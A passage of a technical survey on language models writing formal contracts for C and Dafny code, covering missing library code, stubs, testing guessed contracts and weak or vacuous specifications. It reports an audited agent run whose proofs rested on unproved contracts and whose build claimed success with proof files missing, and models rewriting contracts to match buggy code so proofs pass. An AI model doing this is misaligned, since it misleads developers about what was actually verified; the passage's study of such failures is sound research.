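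The agent had written eight headers, seven to replace missing ones and one to declare an external function that looks up parameters. Li and colleagues report that nothing established whether these headers matched the library's real declarations. Their audit also did not check whether the external functions satisfy the contracts assumed for them, so it is unknown whether they do.

Most of the 11 proofs relied on contracts that nobody had proved:

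| What the function does | Functions proved | Unproved contract the proof relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Returns a fixed error code | 4 | None |
| Makes a single call to an external function | 5 | That of the external function |
| Passes its arguments to an initialization function | 2 | That of the initialization function |

None of the 11 functions contains a loop or reads or writes memory directly. The functions that do the actual hashing remained unproved.

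The audit found a mistake in the contract of `ClearFree`, an external function that frees memory. The precondition requires the memory to contain a suitable object, but doesn't require it to have come from an allocator. A caller could therefore satisfy the contract with a local variable, although freeing a local variable is an error in C.

The contracts of the two initialization functions had a different problem. They allowed the caller to pass a null pointer but guaranteed a complete object at that address afterwards, which is impossible. The real code returns an error code when given a null pointer, so it does not meet these contracts. Since the code was available, trying to prove the function bodies could have exposed the mistake. The agent had not proved them, but two of its finished proofs already relied on their contracts.

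The build reported success even though six of the ten handwritten proof files it listed were missing.

This was a single run with one model, audited by the developers of a competing system. It shows that an agent can make these mistakes, but not how often. Li and colleagues do not claim that the library is unsafe. ACCORD's proofs also rely on assumed contracts for external functions, although it lists them for human review.

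### Experiments that vary the context

To measure how much missing code matters, researchers would have to run the same model on the same functions with and without their callees' code. For C, the experiments with AutoSpec, SpecSyn and VERDICT come closest, but none isolates the effect of missing code.

AutoSpec and SpecSyn both did better when they gave the model a program piece by piece instead of whole. More context can therefore be harmful, but the model also had a larger task when it received the whole program. VERDICT's ablation removed the agents' provisional contracts but not their access to the code.

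*Agentic Specification Generator for Move Programs* (Fu, Xu and Kim, 2025) describes a related experiment in Move, a language for blockchain programs that has its own specification language and verifier. The paper's tool, MSG, generated verifiable specifications for 300 of 357 functions (84%) with OpenAI's o3-mini. MSG prepares two versions of each prompt. One inserts the code of called functions directly into the calling function where possible, and the other lists their definitions next to it.

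Inserting the code of selected callees allowed MSG to handle 7 more of the 357 functions (2%), or 20 more (6%) in a simpler version that wrote all the clauses with a single prompt. The way a prompt presents the callees' code therefore makes some difference, at least in Move. But the prompt contained that code either way, so the experiment does not show what happens when it is missing.

Fu and colleagues also give an example of a caller's specification that depends on those of its callees. Their function `transfer` moves money between two accounts by calling `withdraw` and `deposit`. To verify which global data `transfer` modifies, Move's verifier also needs matching clauses for `withdraw` and `deposit`. MSG therefore instructs the model to write those clauses too.

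A direct test in C could use callees whose code is available and vary how much the model sees: the full code, only a contract, only a header or just the call. The model would write contracts for the caller and any callee without one. Researchers could then restore the hidden code, check the guessed contracts with WP and tests, and count visible failures separately from proofs that rely on a false contract. A full-proof rate does not make that distinction.

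### How excluded programs affect published rates

Many benchmarks avoid the problem by leaving out programs with missing code. Zhou and colleagues excluded programs with undefined function calls from one of AutoACSL's four datasets, explaining that such programs cannot be fully verified. They kept 93 programs but do not report how many they removed.

If Zhou and colleagues had removed 31 programs, for example, counting those programs as failures would have lowered Gemini 3's full-proof rate on this dataset from 94% to 70%.

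The selection for CASP, which supplied most of AutoACSL's programs, was stricter. Hertzberg and colleagues kept only files that needed nothing beyond the standard C libraries, which removed 60% of the files with usable ACSL. Fan and colleagues also took only single-file programs from the VeriFast repository.

The success rates from these benchmarks apply to code whose dependencies are available, which may be only part of a real project. Suppose a third of a project's functions call code that is missing, and a tool fully proves 94% of the others. The tool has then verified at most 63% of the project's functions without relying on guesses about the missing code, and fewer if some of the proven functions call others whose contracts depend on such guesses.

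Including programs with missing code would not necessarily lower the published rates. WP can prove every goal in `scaled` if the model guesses that the reading is at least 1, but not if the model writes an accurate contract. A benchmark that counted only full proofs would score the false guess above the accurate contract, so leaving these programs out may be better than scoring them this way. To include them fairly, researchers would have to report proofs that rely on assumed contracts separately, and check those contracts against the real library where its code is available.

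## Replacing missing library code with documentation, tests and stubs

A developer who must verify a caller without its callee's code has four options. The table lists them in the order they are usually worth trying and shows what the caller's proof depends on in each case.

| Option | What the caller's proof depends on |
|---|---|
| Use a contract that experts have already written | The experts' accuracy, or a proof of the library's code if its developers published one |
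| Derive a contract from documentation or callers | The accuracy of the documentation and of the model's reading of it |
| Test the derived contract against the compiled library | The absence of violations that the tests did not reach |
| Replace the function with a stub and use a bounded model checker | The stub allowing everything the library can do, and sufficient loop bounds |

### Contracts that experts have already written

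Frama-C's headers contain ACSL contracts for many functions in the C standard library and in POSIX, the common programming interface of Unix-like systems. The `memcpy` contract, for example, requires a readable source and a writable destination that do not overlap. It states that the function writes only to the destination, which then holds the source's contents. A model that annotates code calling `memcpy` does not need to write this contract and should not be allowed to change it.

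WP assumes these contracts without proving them, but reviewing them is manageable because a program usually calls only a small part of the library. The headers do not help with a vendor's library, such as the one that contains `read_sample`.

Some libraries come with contracts that their developers have checked against the code. For example, the developers of mlkem-native, an implementation of the encryption standard ML-KEM, verify it with the bounded model checker CBMC. However, *Function Contracts for Bounded Model Checking of C Programs* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that 68 of the 197 contracts in the library's main source directory have no postcondition. A caller's proof can use these 68 to establish which memory a function may change, but not what the function computes.

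Expert contracts also contain mistakes. *Small Harnesses, Default Checks, Limited Coverage* (Kolyakov, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) describes one in mlkem-native, in the contract for a function that copies the array `x` into `r` if a flag is zero and should otherwise leave `r` unchanged. For a nonzero flag, the postcondition compares `r[i]` with `old(r)[i]`. But `old(r)` saves only the pointer, so the postcondition compares each current element with itself and always holds. The same mistake is possible in ACSL, where `\old(r)[i]` is the current element and `\old(r[i])` is the earlier one. The mistake makes the contract too weak rather than false, so it can block a caller's proof but cannot support a wrong one.

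### Deriving a contract from documentation and callers

If no contract exists, a model can write one from the header and the documentation. Suppose the sensor library's manual states that `read_sample` returns 0 if it succeeds and then stores a reading from 0 to 1,023. The contract would be:

```c
/*@ requires mem: \valid(out);
    assigns \result, *out;
    ensures range: \result == 0 ==> 0 <= *out <= 1023;
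*/
int read_sample(int *out);
```

The `assigns` clause is the least certain part, because manuals often leave out the global variables that a function changes.

The code that calls a function is another source of information about it, since it shows what the caller's author expected of the function. *FM-Agent* (Ding, Wang and Chen, 2026) uses this idea to find bugs in large programs. Its tool starts with a program's entry functions and works down, specifying each function only after its callers, except where functions call each other recursively. For each function, a language model writes a specification in English and notes what the function relies on its callees to do. To specify a callee, the model combines the notes from its callers with the callee's own code and background material such as the C standard.

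This order keeps the model from copying a callee's bugs into its specification. In a C compiler written by Anthropic's Claude Code, a function that recognizes keywords rejects any word that does not start with one of 16 characters, so it misses `nullptr`. When Claude Code specified the function from its code alone, it described the restriction as intended behavior. The specification derived from the callers covered all C keywords, and checking the code against that specification exposed the bug.

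With Claude Sonnet 4.6, FM-Agent found 522 new bugs in four AI-written systems and confirmed them with test cases. Of these, 339 were in the C compiler, where a simpler version of FM-Agent found 57. The simpler version lacked both the callers' expectations and the step-by-step reasoning about the code, so the comparison does not show how much the expectations contributed. FM-Agent does not guarantee that the code is correct, because a language model judges whether the code meets its specification.

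FM-Agent can work from callers' expectations because it then compares them with the callee's code. This is risky when that code is missing. For example, a model that reads only `scaled`, which divides by the reading, will infer that a successful reading is never zero. `scaled` needs this to be true, but the library can successfully return a reading of zero.

Combining the contracts inferred from several callers can make the problem worse. If one caller relies on {P1} f {Q1} and another on {P2} f {Q2}, Ding and colleagues describe the combined contract as {P1 or P2} f {Q1 and Q2}. Each further caller can only weaken the precondition and strengthen the postcondition. Both changes can go unnoticed when there is no function body to check the contract against.

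The earlier example of `id`, which returns its argument, shows how this can happen. One caller passes 1 and requires a nonzero result, while another passes 0 and requires nothing of the result. The combined contract accepts 0 or 1 and guarantees a nonzero result, which is false for `id(0)`. In FM-Agent, a language model combines the expectations and may detect such a conflict. A safer formula ties each expectation to its own case, so that if P1 held before the call, Q1 holds afterwards, and likewise for P2 and Q2.

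Callers' expectations are still useful if the developer keeps them out of the assumed contract and compares them with the documentation. For `read_sample`, the manual allows a reading of 0, which the caller cannot handle, so the comparison reveals the bug in `scaled` before anyone runs the verifier.

### Testing a guessed contract

A developer who has the compiled library can test a guessed contract by calling the library. *Verification Modulo Tested Library Contracts* (Uppar, Muhammad and colleagues, 2026) combines such tests with a proof of the calling program, or client. Its method looks for library contracts that, if they hold, make the client provably correct, and that no call found by a test generator with a fixed budget violates.

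Their tool, Dualis, works as follows:

1. A learner proposes contracts for the library functions and loop invariants for the client.
2. The solver Z3 checks whether these prove the client's assertions. If not, the learner gets a counterexample and tries again.
3. Once the proof succeeds, the fuzzer AFL++ generates sequences of library calls and checks the contracts as the code runs.
4. If a call violates a contract, Dualis records the values before and after it. Every later version of the contract must allow them.
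5. The process ends when the proof succeeds and the tests find no violation.

The tests are needed because a solver can satisfy the proof conditions with absurd contracts. For example, the contract "false" makes every client provable, even though no call can satisfy it. The first test refutes it, so contradictory contracts like this are easy to catch.

The learner must also generalize from the recorded calls. If it only added each call to the contract as an exception, the tests would keep finding new violations. Dualis solved far fewer programs when Uppar and colleagues replaced its learners with cvc5, a solver not designed to generalize.

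### Modular and contextual contracts

Uppar and colleagues distinguish two kinds of contract. A modular contract must hold for every use of the library, so the fuzzer calls the library directly in any state it can construct. A contextual contract must hold only at a particular call in a particular client, so the fuzzer runs the client and observes its calls to the library.

In their example, a client inserts non-negative integers into a set, removes them all and asserts that their sum is non-negative. If the library has a function `min` that returns the smallest element, modular contracts can describe how each operation affects the minimum. Under the modular contract for `remove`, if the set is non-empty and its minimum is non-negative, the returned value is non-negative and the set is afterwards either empty or still has a non-negative minimum. The contextual contract is that `remove` returns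 a non-negative number unless the set is empty. This is true in the example client but false in one that inserts -5.

The experiments used 43 C++ programs that call data-structure libraries. The programs have 100 to 3,000 lines each, and many were adapted from code by Facebook and Google. SeaHorn, a conventional automatic verifier, could handle only seven of them.

| Learner | Solved with modular contracts, of 43 | Solved with contextual contracts, of 43 |
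|---|---|---|
| Decision trees | 19 | 21 |
| Decision trees using formulas proposed by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 | 28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro alone | 38 | 41 |

These results are relevant to missing code because Gemini's prompt included the client and the signatures of the library functions, but not their bodies. However, the conditions were favorable because the libraries provide common containers such as sets, maps and queues, whose behavior a model can largely predict from their names. Gemini's totals also include programs that it solved in only one of its repeated runs.

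Uppar and colleagues inspected the final contracts and judged them all correct. For repeated runs, they used a solver to compare the contracts with ones they had already approved. Another 30 minutes of fuzzing per contract found no violations. However, these clients were correct, so proving them did not require a false contract.

The Dualis evaluation therefore also included 30 incorrect clients, each written with a bug on a path so rare that the fuzzer never reached it. For example, a client might insert only positive numbers except when a running total equals 1,729. Dualis accepted none of the 30 with modular contracts and 11 with contextual contracts.

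The difference comes from what the fuzzer may do. A modular test can insert a negative number and refute the guessed contract that `remove` always returns a positive number. If the learner then adds the precondition that all elements are positive, the client's proof fails because the client does not always satisfy it. A contextual test covers only what happens when the client runs, and the rare path never executed in these runs. Uppar and colleagues note that the bugs are artificial, so the share of 11 in 30 is not an estimate for real programs. The result is still a good reason to prefer modular contracts where the learner can find them.

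Modular tests can also miss a faulty contract, because they may not reach the library state in which it fails. The tests in the main experiment exercised, on average, about half of the possible jumps between blocks of code. With only a compiled library, a developer can run similar tests but may find it harder to measure which code they reached.

Dualis would also need to be extended for typical C code. Its contracts have no frame conditions, because it assumes that clients access the library's data only through the library's functions. For C, the tests would also have to compare global variables and other shared memory before and after each call.

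### Which tests refute a guess about `read_sample`

The simplest test of the guess that `x` is at least 1 sets `x` to 0, calls the function and checks the result:

```c
int x = 0;
int r = read_sample(&x);
assert(x >= 1);
```

The test fails if the sensor reads 0, or if the call is unsuccessful and leaves `x` unchanged. The second failure can happen only in a modular test, because `scaled` sets `x` to 1 before the call.

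A model can respond to a failed call by limiting its guess to successful calls. The new guess, `\result == 0 ==> *out >= 1`, is also wrong, but it is still enough to prove the division safe because `scaled` divides only after a successful call. The next table compares it with the other wrong guesses about this function.

| Guess | Call that refutes it |
|---|---|
| `assigns \nothing` | Any successful call, if `x` starts at a value the sensor cannot return, such as 2,000 |
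| `assigns \nothing` and `*out == 5` | Any call, if `x` starts at a value other than 5 |
| `*out >= 1` | A successful reading of 0, or a failed call that leaves `x` at 0 |
| `\result == 0 ==> *out >= 1` | Only a successful reading of 0 |

If all 1,024 readings were equally likely, 1,000 successful calls would miss the value 0 about 38% of the time, and it would take about 3,100 calls to have a 95% chance of seeing it. Real readings are less evenly spread. A temperature sensor on a desk may return values near 500 all day, and then no number of calls will refute the guess. A fuzzer doesn't help either, because it varies the function's inputs, which don't affect the reading.

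The tester therefore has to make the sensor produce the extreme values listed in the manual. If the sensor measures a voltage, for example, connecting its input to ground should produce a reading of 0.

Tests can miss a return value of 0 if the library produces it only after a hardware fault that the tester cannot reproduce, or only in a later version. A guess that rules out 0 would then pass the tests despite being false. If the manual allows a reading of 0, the contract should allow it too, even if the library never returns 0 during testing.

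### How a bounded model checker replaces a call

A bounded model checker can use a contract to build a stub. In ESBMC, a checker for C, Wang and colleagues replace each call with code that checks the precondition, gives arbitrary values to everything the function may change, and then assumes the postcondition. For the documented contract of `read_sample`, the stub amounts to this:

```c
/* replaces r = read_sample(&x); */
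assert(&x != NULL);                       /* precondition */
x = nondet_int();                         /* any value */
r = nondet_int();                         /* any value */
assume(r != 0 || (0 <= x && x <= 1023));  /* postcondition */
```

The checker considers all values of `x` and `r` that satisfy the assumption. In `scaled`, it would find that `r = 0` and `x = 0` lead to a division by zero. WP treats calls in much the same way, but a model checker reports the failing values directly. *ConVer* uses such stubs to check a program's callers separately from its callees.

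If the function has a body, ESBMC can check the contract against it. It records the values of the global variables that the contract does not list, runs the body from any state that satisfies the precondition, and checks that those variables are unchanged and the postcondition holds. Wang and colleagues argue, partly with machine-checked proofs, that if a function passes this check, replacing calls to it with the contract hides no error that ESBMC would have found using the body and the same loop bound. If the function has no body, ESBMC cannot run the check, so the argument does not apply.

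The implementation also has gaps. Its check of a function's body does not cover heap memory or global pointers, so a function that appends a node to a linked list could pass with an incomplete frame condition. At replaced calls, ESBMC does not yet properly check preconditions on buffer size. Wang and colleagues therefore require only that pointers are not null, which would not catch a caller passing a buffer that is too short.

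### How restrictive a stub should be

A developer who has no reliable contract for a library function can replace the function with a stub that returns any value of the right type. If the checker finds no error, the result does not depend on a guess about the returned value. But the checker may report errors for values that the real function never returns, and restricting the stub's return values to avoid these false reports can hide real errors.

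*AutoSOUP* (Amusuo, Le Lievre et al., 2026) gives an example in which a function fills an array of ten cells. The function gets the number of records, `n`, from another function and loops while `i <= n` instead of `i < n`. The checker misses this bug if a stub limits `n` to less than 10, because the loop then stays within the array. If the stub also allows 10, the loop writes to an eleventh cell and the checker reports the error.

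AutoSOUP generates unit proofs, which are small test programs that call one function with arbitrary inputs so that CBMC can check it and nearby code for memory errors. It begins with stubs that return arbitrary values. If some code is unreachable because a stub does not write through its pointer arguments, AutoSOUP makes the stub write arbitrary values through them. For each error CBMC reports, a language model proposes an assumption that would rule it out. The model then checks the assumption against the real callers and the code of the functions that the stubs replace. If these can violate the assumption and cause the error, AutoSOUP reports a bug. Otherwise, it keeps the assumption in the unit proof, where people can review it.

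Amusuo and colleagues reintroduced 60 known vulnerabilities in three embedded operating systems. AutoSOUP with GPT-5.3-Codex exposed 40 of them, and Codex, a general coding agent, exposed 17. Inaccurate assumptions about the surrounding code caused 14 of Codex's misses but only 2 of AutoSOUP's. This suggests that starting with permissive stubs and justifying each restriction is worth the effort. For a library without source code, however, AutoSOUP would have no function bodies to check its assumptions against.

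An earlier study, *Do Unit Proofs Work?* (Amusuo, Patil and colleagues, 2025), also derived stubs from the errors that CBMC reported, but without a language model. It added assumptions only when an error came from unknown code. The researchers wrote 73 unit proofs by hand, taking an average of 87 minutes each, and used them to look for 89 known memory defects. The proofs exposed 66 defects (74%), and larger loop bounds exposed another 8. CBMC missed 10 because it ran out of memory. The method can miss defects where one unit creates a bad pointer and another uses it, because each unit proof contains only a model of the other unit.

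Real C projects often verify code using stand-ins for the functions it calls. Kolyakov and colleagues examined 2,005 verification harnesses, the programs that set up inputs and call the code under test, from 24 open-source projects. Of the 1,320 harnesses for C, 45% replaced at least one function, compared with 5% of those for Rust. About half of the replacements across both languages were contracts that the project had also verified against the function's body. Most of the others were stubs written in the harness file and not checked in this way. The count excludes stubs in shared files, so the share of harnesses with replacements is probably higher.

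### Checks that should fail

Verification can succeed without the checker examining anything. Kolyakov and colleagues found specification errors in 35 of the harnesses. The three kinds of error they describe in detail affect 21 harnesses, all of which verify successfully. In one of them, a mistaken condition excludes every input, so the proof covers no executions.

Wang and colleagues recommend testing for this with deliberate failures. For each successful verification, a script makes one change that should cause verification to fail, such as tightening a postcondition so that the code no longer satisfies it. If the checker still reports success, something is wrong with the setup.

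The method exposed mistakes in the researchers' own experiments. They had tried to check one function against a contract that had no postcondition. In a set of public benchmarks, the code that should report an error called `abort()` instead, which ends the execution without counting as a failure. Every benchmark therefore passed verification, even when they replaced the property with its opposite.

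The same check works for an assumed contract in WP. After a successful call to `read_sample`, a developer can add the false assertion `x != 7`. WP should fail to prove it, because 7 is a possible reading. WP will prove it if the contract mistakenly includes `assigns \nothing` or contradicts itself.

Given the guess that `x` is at least 1, WP cannot prove `x != 7`, so the false contract passes the check. Only the value 0 would expose the error, and a developer would have to know from the manual or a test that the sensor can return 0.

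## Contracts that are proved but say too little or the wrong thing

WP can prove every goal for `clamp_all`, yet a body that overwrites the whole array with `hi` would satisfy the same contract. So would one that fills the array with the smallest possible `int`, because the postcondition `capped` requires only that every element is at most `hi`. The missing clause states what each cell must contain:

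```c
ensures exact: \forall integer k; 0 <= k < n ==>
  a[k] == (\old(a[k]) <= hi ? \old(a[k]) : hi);
```

Proving `exact` takes the stronger loop invariants described earlier, including `rest`. `capped` follows from `exact`, so the annotator can then delete it.

Experts leave such gaps too. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral et al., 2026) describes a case from IronFleet, a distributed system verified in Dafny. IronFleet's specification did not require the system to execute each request exactly once, so when researchers disabled the code that removes duplicate requests, the system still passed verification.

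### Weak, vacuous and unfaithful contracts

Silva and colleagues define a contract's strength by the outputs it allows. Let P(x) be the precondition for an input x, and let Q(x, y) be the postcondition for that input and an output y, where y includes any memory the function modified. Let A(x) be the set of outputs y for which Q(x, y) holds.

- A contract is strong if at least one input satisfies P, and A(x) has exactly one member for every input that does.
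- It is weak if A(x) has more than one member for some input that satisfies P.
- It is vacuous if no input satisfies P.
- It is infeasible if A(x) is empty for some input that satisfies P. No code that returns can meet such a contract, so the danger is mainly in assumed contracts for missing code.

For the array {5, 9, 2} and `hi = 6`, `capped` allows {5, 6, 2}, {6, 6, 6} and many other results, while `exact` allows only {5, 6, 2}.

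These definitions depend only on the contract, but faithfulness also depends on the requirement. A weak contract can be faithful if the requirement permits several answers, such as the position of any element above `hi`. A strong contract allows only one output, and is unfaithful if that output is wrong.

The second problem can arise when a model copies a bug from the code into the contract. Suppose the loop condition in `clamp_all` is mistyped as `i < n - 1`, so the loop skips the last cell. The model may write a postcondition that requires every cell except the last to be capped and the last to be unchanged. WP can prove this postcondition, and the contract then presents the bug as intended behavior.

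Contracts that verify are often weak. *Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) examined 14,936 verified contracts for Java methods, nearly all written by six language models. Of these, 22.7% had no postcondition. Only 35.6% both accepted at least three quarters of the correct outputs in a set of tests and rejected at least three quarters of the wrong ones.

Vacuous contracts were mostly a problem for Houdini, the older algorithm that deletes candidate annotations the verifier refutes. In 90.7% of its verified contracts with a postcondition, the precondition rejected every valid input. Checking a function's body can never refute a precondition, so contradictory candidates such as `n < hi` and `n > hi` both survive. A tool that filters a language model's preconditions in the same way can also keep contradictory ones unless it checks them at real calls.

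### What happens when the code is wrong

A developer usually verifies code without knowing whether it is correct. To test this situation, Wang and colleagues, in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, supplemented the correct contest programs described earlier with 903 faulty ones. People had submitted these to the same 500 problems, and they had produced wrong answers. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-v4-pro each received the problem statement and the faulty code, with no hint that it was faulty. A faithful contract should make verification of this code fail.

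Verification can also fail for many other reasons, so Wang and colleagues tested the contracts with E-ACSL, a Frama-C plug-in that turns annotations into runtime checks. They ran each program on up to 40 contest tests, favoring those it was known to fail. They counted a contract as faithful if WP could not prove it and the checks stopped more than 40% of the runs that gave a wrong answer.

| Model | Annotations parse, of 903 | Judged faithful | Every goal proved despite the bug |
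|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 727 | 235 (26%) | 33 (3.7%) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 490 | 222 (25%) | 83 (9.2%) |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 513 | 219 (24%) | 69 (7.6%) |

The middle column is a rough estimate. The rule does not account for how often a contract stops runs that give the right answer, so even `ensures \false` would count as faithful. On the other hand, the method left 303 of GPT-5.5's contracts unclassified, and some of these may be faithful. GPT-5.5 often wrote auxiliary predicates and axioms that were too complex for the runtime checks. When people classified 50 contracts per model, their agreement with the automatic labels was 0.51 to 0.57, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

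The last column does not depend on that judgment, and it can be compared with the results for correct programs. With the same kind of input, WP fully proved GPT-5.5's contracts for 25.2% of the correct programs, about seven times the rate for faulty ones. For GPT-5.4-mini, the rates were 14.6% for correct programs and 9.2% for faulty ones, so a full proof was little evidence that a program was correct. Of the 156 programs that WP fully proved with GPT-5.4-mini's contracts, 83 were faulty. This collection has almost two faulty programs for every correct one, and that share would be lower in a collection with a smaller proportion of faulty programs.

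The risk was greatest for programs without loops. Among the 193 faulty programs of this kind, WP fully proved 33% with GPT-5.4-mini's contracts and 9% with GPT-5.5's. For faulty programs with loops, the rates were 3% and 2%, largely because few programs with loops are proved at all.

Wang and colleagues divide the 185 wrongly proved contracts into 111 that were wrong because of the faulty code and 74 that were too weak. This split is less certain than the total because the tests run the faulty program itself. A contract that copied the program's bug exactly would accept every run, so the published rule would label it too weak.

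### RULER and the limits of repair

Wang and colleagues also tried to prevent the copying. Their method, RULER, first has the model write the expected preconditions and postconditions from the problem statement alone. The model then receives the code and writes the full annotations, which it revises using feedback from Frama-C. After each round, a language model judges whether to continue. RULER can stop with a failed proof if the judge rates the contract as faithful, whereas an ordinary repair loop would keep changing the contract.

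| Method, all three models together | Correct programs fully proved, of 1,500 attempts | Contracts judged faithful for faulty programs, of 2,709 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 277 (18.5%) | 676 (25.0%) |
| RULER without revision | 248 (16.5%) | 680 (25.1%) |
| RULER with revision | 364 (24.3%) | 799 (29.5%) |

Starting from the requirement made little difference on its own, and most of the gain came from revision. For GPT-5.5, revision helped with correct programs but slightly reduced the number of faithful contracts for faulty ones, from 256 to 251. Its result on faulty programs was best after one round of repair and got worse in later rounds. When a goal is unproved, the model may change the contract to match the code, and if the code is wrong, the contract then repeats the error. With GPT-5.5, RULER with revision used about 111,000 tokens per program, compared with 13,000 for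 a single answer.

### Proofs as a test of correctness

Wang and colleagues tested whether a developer could use generated contracts to decide if a program is correct. They compared the contracts with HoarePrompt, in which a model describes in English what holds at each point in the program and then judges whether the program meets the requirement. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct programs accepted and the share of faulty programs rejected, on which guessing scores 50%.

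The published balanced accuracy for GPT-5.5's single-answer contracts is 26%, which is worse than guessing, but the calculation counts a faulty program as accepted unless its contract was judged faithful, even when WP failed to prove the contract. The second row below counts a program as accepted only when WP fully proved its contract.

| Method with GPT-5.5 | Correct programs accepted | Faulty programs accepted | Balanced accuracy |
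|---|---|---|---|
| HoarePrompt | 87.5% | 6.4% | 91% |
| Full proof of a single-answer contract | 25.2% | 3.7% | 61% |

HoarePrompt ran on only 557 of the 1,403 programs, so small differences mean little, but its advantage in balanced accuracy is far too large to come from the smaller sample. The proofs do worse because they reject three quarters of the correct programs, not because they accept most of the faulty ones. However, HoarePrompt gives only a model's judgment, which a developer cannot check the way they can check a proof.

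### Requiring alignment as well as a proof

In *From Natural Language to Verified C*, by Wang and Sun, the VeriGen-C system writes C code and contracts together. It counts as succeeding on a task only if WP proves every goal and a separate check finds that the contract aligns with the requirement.

The check has three steps. First, a script rejects contracts without a postcondition about the function's purpose. A language model then splits the requirement into clauses and records whether the contract covers, omits or contradicts each one, or is unclear about it. Finally, fixed rules use these records to decide whether to accept the contract at three levels: covering at least one branch of the required behavior, covering the main relation between input and output, and covering the whole requirement.

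| Task set | Tasks | Every goal proved | Proved and aligned | Proved and aligned in a single GPT-5.4 answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval-X | 164 | 95 | 73 (44.5%) | 9 (5.5%) |
| FM-Bench | 70 | 61 | 56 (80.0%) | 31 (44.3%) |
| LiveCodeBench Lite | 201 | 142 | 118 (58.7%) | 13 (6.5%) |

The check rejected 51 of the 298 proved contracts (17%). Only 17 of these were the "shell-only" contracts described earlier. The other 34 either contradicted the requirement or could not be matched to it. When a proved contract contradicts the requirement, the code is wrong too, because it does what the contract specifies.

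Much of the alignment came from VeriGen-C's built-in advice on writing provable code and annotations. When generic instructions replaced that advice, WP still proved 104 tasks on LiveCodeBench Lite, but only 50 were aligned.

Wang and Sun caution that nothing proves the contract matches the English requirement, and that an accepted contract may be incomplete. The success counts combine all three levels, so some of the 247 accepted contracts may cover only a single branch.

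### Checks and what they catch

Several checks can expose a bad contract after the proof succeeds. They differ mainly in whether they compare the contract with the code or with an independent statement of what the function should do.

| Check | Weak contract | Vacuous precondition | Bug copied from the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find an input that satisfies the precondition | Misses | Catches | Misses |
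| Change the code and rerun the proof | Often catches | Catches | Misses |
| Prove that equal inputs give equal results | Catches | Misses | Misses |
| Test the contract on right and wrong outputs | Catches on tested inputs | Catches | Catches on tested inputs |
| Prove a client's assertion about a known result | Catches on that input | Catches | Catches on that input |
| Review by a person or model | Sometimes catches | Sometimes catches | Sometimes catches |

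#### Satisfiable preconditions

Silva and colleagues check for a vacuous precondition in Dafny by adding `assert false` and confirming that its proof fails, much as WP's smoke tests do. Neither check is conclusive, but if WP proves the `requires` clauses at a concrete call such as `clamp_all(b, 3, 6)`, at least one input satisfies them. This does not show that the precondition is broad enough, so the calls should include unusual inputs that the function ought to accept, such as an empty array.

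#### Changing the code

*SpecSyn* strengthens ACSL contracts by finding code changes that the contracts fail to rule out. In Dafny, *MutDafny* (2025) reports that specifications ruled out an average of 82% of such changes across 794 programs.

A change may survive because it has no effect on the program's results, even if the specification is strong. Of 284 survivors analyzed in *MutDafny*, 157 were equivalent to the original program and 77 pointed to a weak specification. In SpecSyn, Ma and colleagues reduce this problem by leaving out 35 of 188 kinds of change because they cannot alter behavior. They also discard a changed program if it compiles to the same binary as the original.

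The opposite mistake is to credit the contract when the proof fails for another reason. If `clamp_all` is changed to run from the last cell to the first, it still meets the contract, but the proof fails because the old loop invariants no longer fit the loop. A simple count of failed proofs would include this as a change that the contract ruled out. Misu and colleagues found that only 27% of the detections in one Java mutation score came from a postcondition that rejected the changed code. The rest came from timeouts and other failed checks.

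DafnyCert avoids both mistakes. It counts a contract as weak only if Dafny proves a changed version of the program against the same contract and the two versions give different results on a permitted input. This check automatically exposed 3,055 of 3,323 weak contracts (92%). A good first change to try is the simplest one, replacing the whole body with default return values, which alone exposed 69% of a sample of 431 weak contracts.

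None of this helps when a contract copies a bug from the program. For example, the contract may require the last cell to stay unchanged because the faulty loop skips it. If a tool then changes the loop condition back to `i < n`, the proof fails, and the correct program counts as an error that the contract caught.

#### Equal inputs, equal results

To prove that a contract is strong, DafnyCert calls the function twice on equal inputs and asks the verifier to show that the results are equal. The same idea works in C:

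```c
/*@ requires n >= 0;
    requires \valid(a + (0 .. n-1)) && \valid(b + (0 .. n-1));
    requires \separated(a + (0 .. n-1), b + (0 .. n-1));
    requires \forall integer k; 0 <= k < n ==> a[k] == b[k];
*/
void same_result(int *a, int *b, int n, int hi)
{
  clamp_all(a, n, hi);
  clamp_all(b, n, hi);
  //@ assert \forall integer k; 0 <= k < n ==> a[k] == b[k];
}
```

WP uses only the contract of `clamp_all` at the two calls. It can prove the assertion with `exact` but not with `capped`, which allows one array to end as {5, 6, 2} and the other as {6, 6, 6}. In Dafny, this check automatically confirmed 515 of 587 strong contracts (88%). The others needed extra proof steps, so a failed proof does not mean that a contract is weak.

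#### Tests and clients

Tests can reveal a bug that a contract has copied from the code if their expected results come from the requirement and not from running the code. The tests should include wrong outputs, because `ensures \true` would pass any test that used only correct ones. For a function that caps each array element at `hi`, given {5, 9, 2} and `hi = 6`, the contract should accept {5, 6, 2} and reject {6, 6, 6}, even though both outputs stay within the limit.

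Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, had models write specifications for 581 contest problems in Verus, a verifier for Rust. Many of the tests came from contestants' attempts to break each other's programs. GPT-5.3-Codex passed on 77% of the problems when its specifications only had to accept valid inputs and correct outputs, but on 58% when they also had to reject invalid inputs and wrong outputs. One problem asked for pairs of numbers with no common factor above 1, but the model's specification required only that the two were not both even, so it accepted 3 and 6.

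Test results can also guide repair. Misu and colleagues gave coding agents the scores from one set of tests and judged the final contracts on another. With these scores, Codex, running GPT-6.1 Sol, wrote adequate postconditions for 75% of the methods in one Java benchmark, up from 60% with verifier feedback alone. For Claude Code, the figure rose from 52% to 62%, but the share of contracts that verified fell from 86% to 74%, so the verification rate alone would have made the test feedback look harmful.

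A client proof applies the same idea using the verifier. After `clamp_all(b, 3, 6)` with `b = {5, 9, 2}`, the client asserts that `b` is {5, 6, 2}. WP can prove this only if the contract rules out every other result for that input. Faria and colleagues required their Dafny contracts to be strong enough for the verifier to prove such test assertions, and they report no underspecified contracts among the 108 problems their models solved. A contract that passes this check can still be too weak for inputs the tests don't cover.

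#### Reviews by people and models

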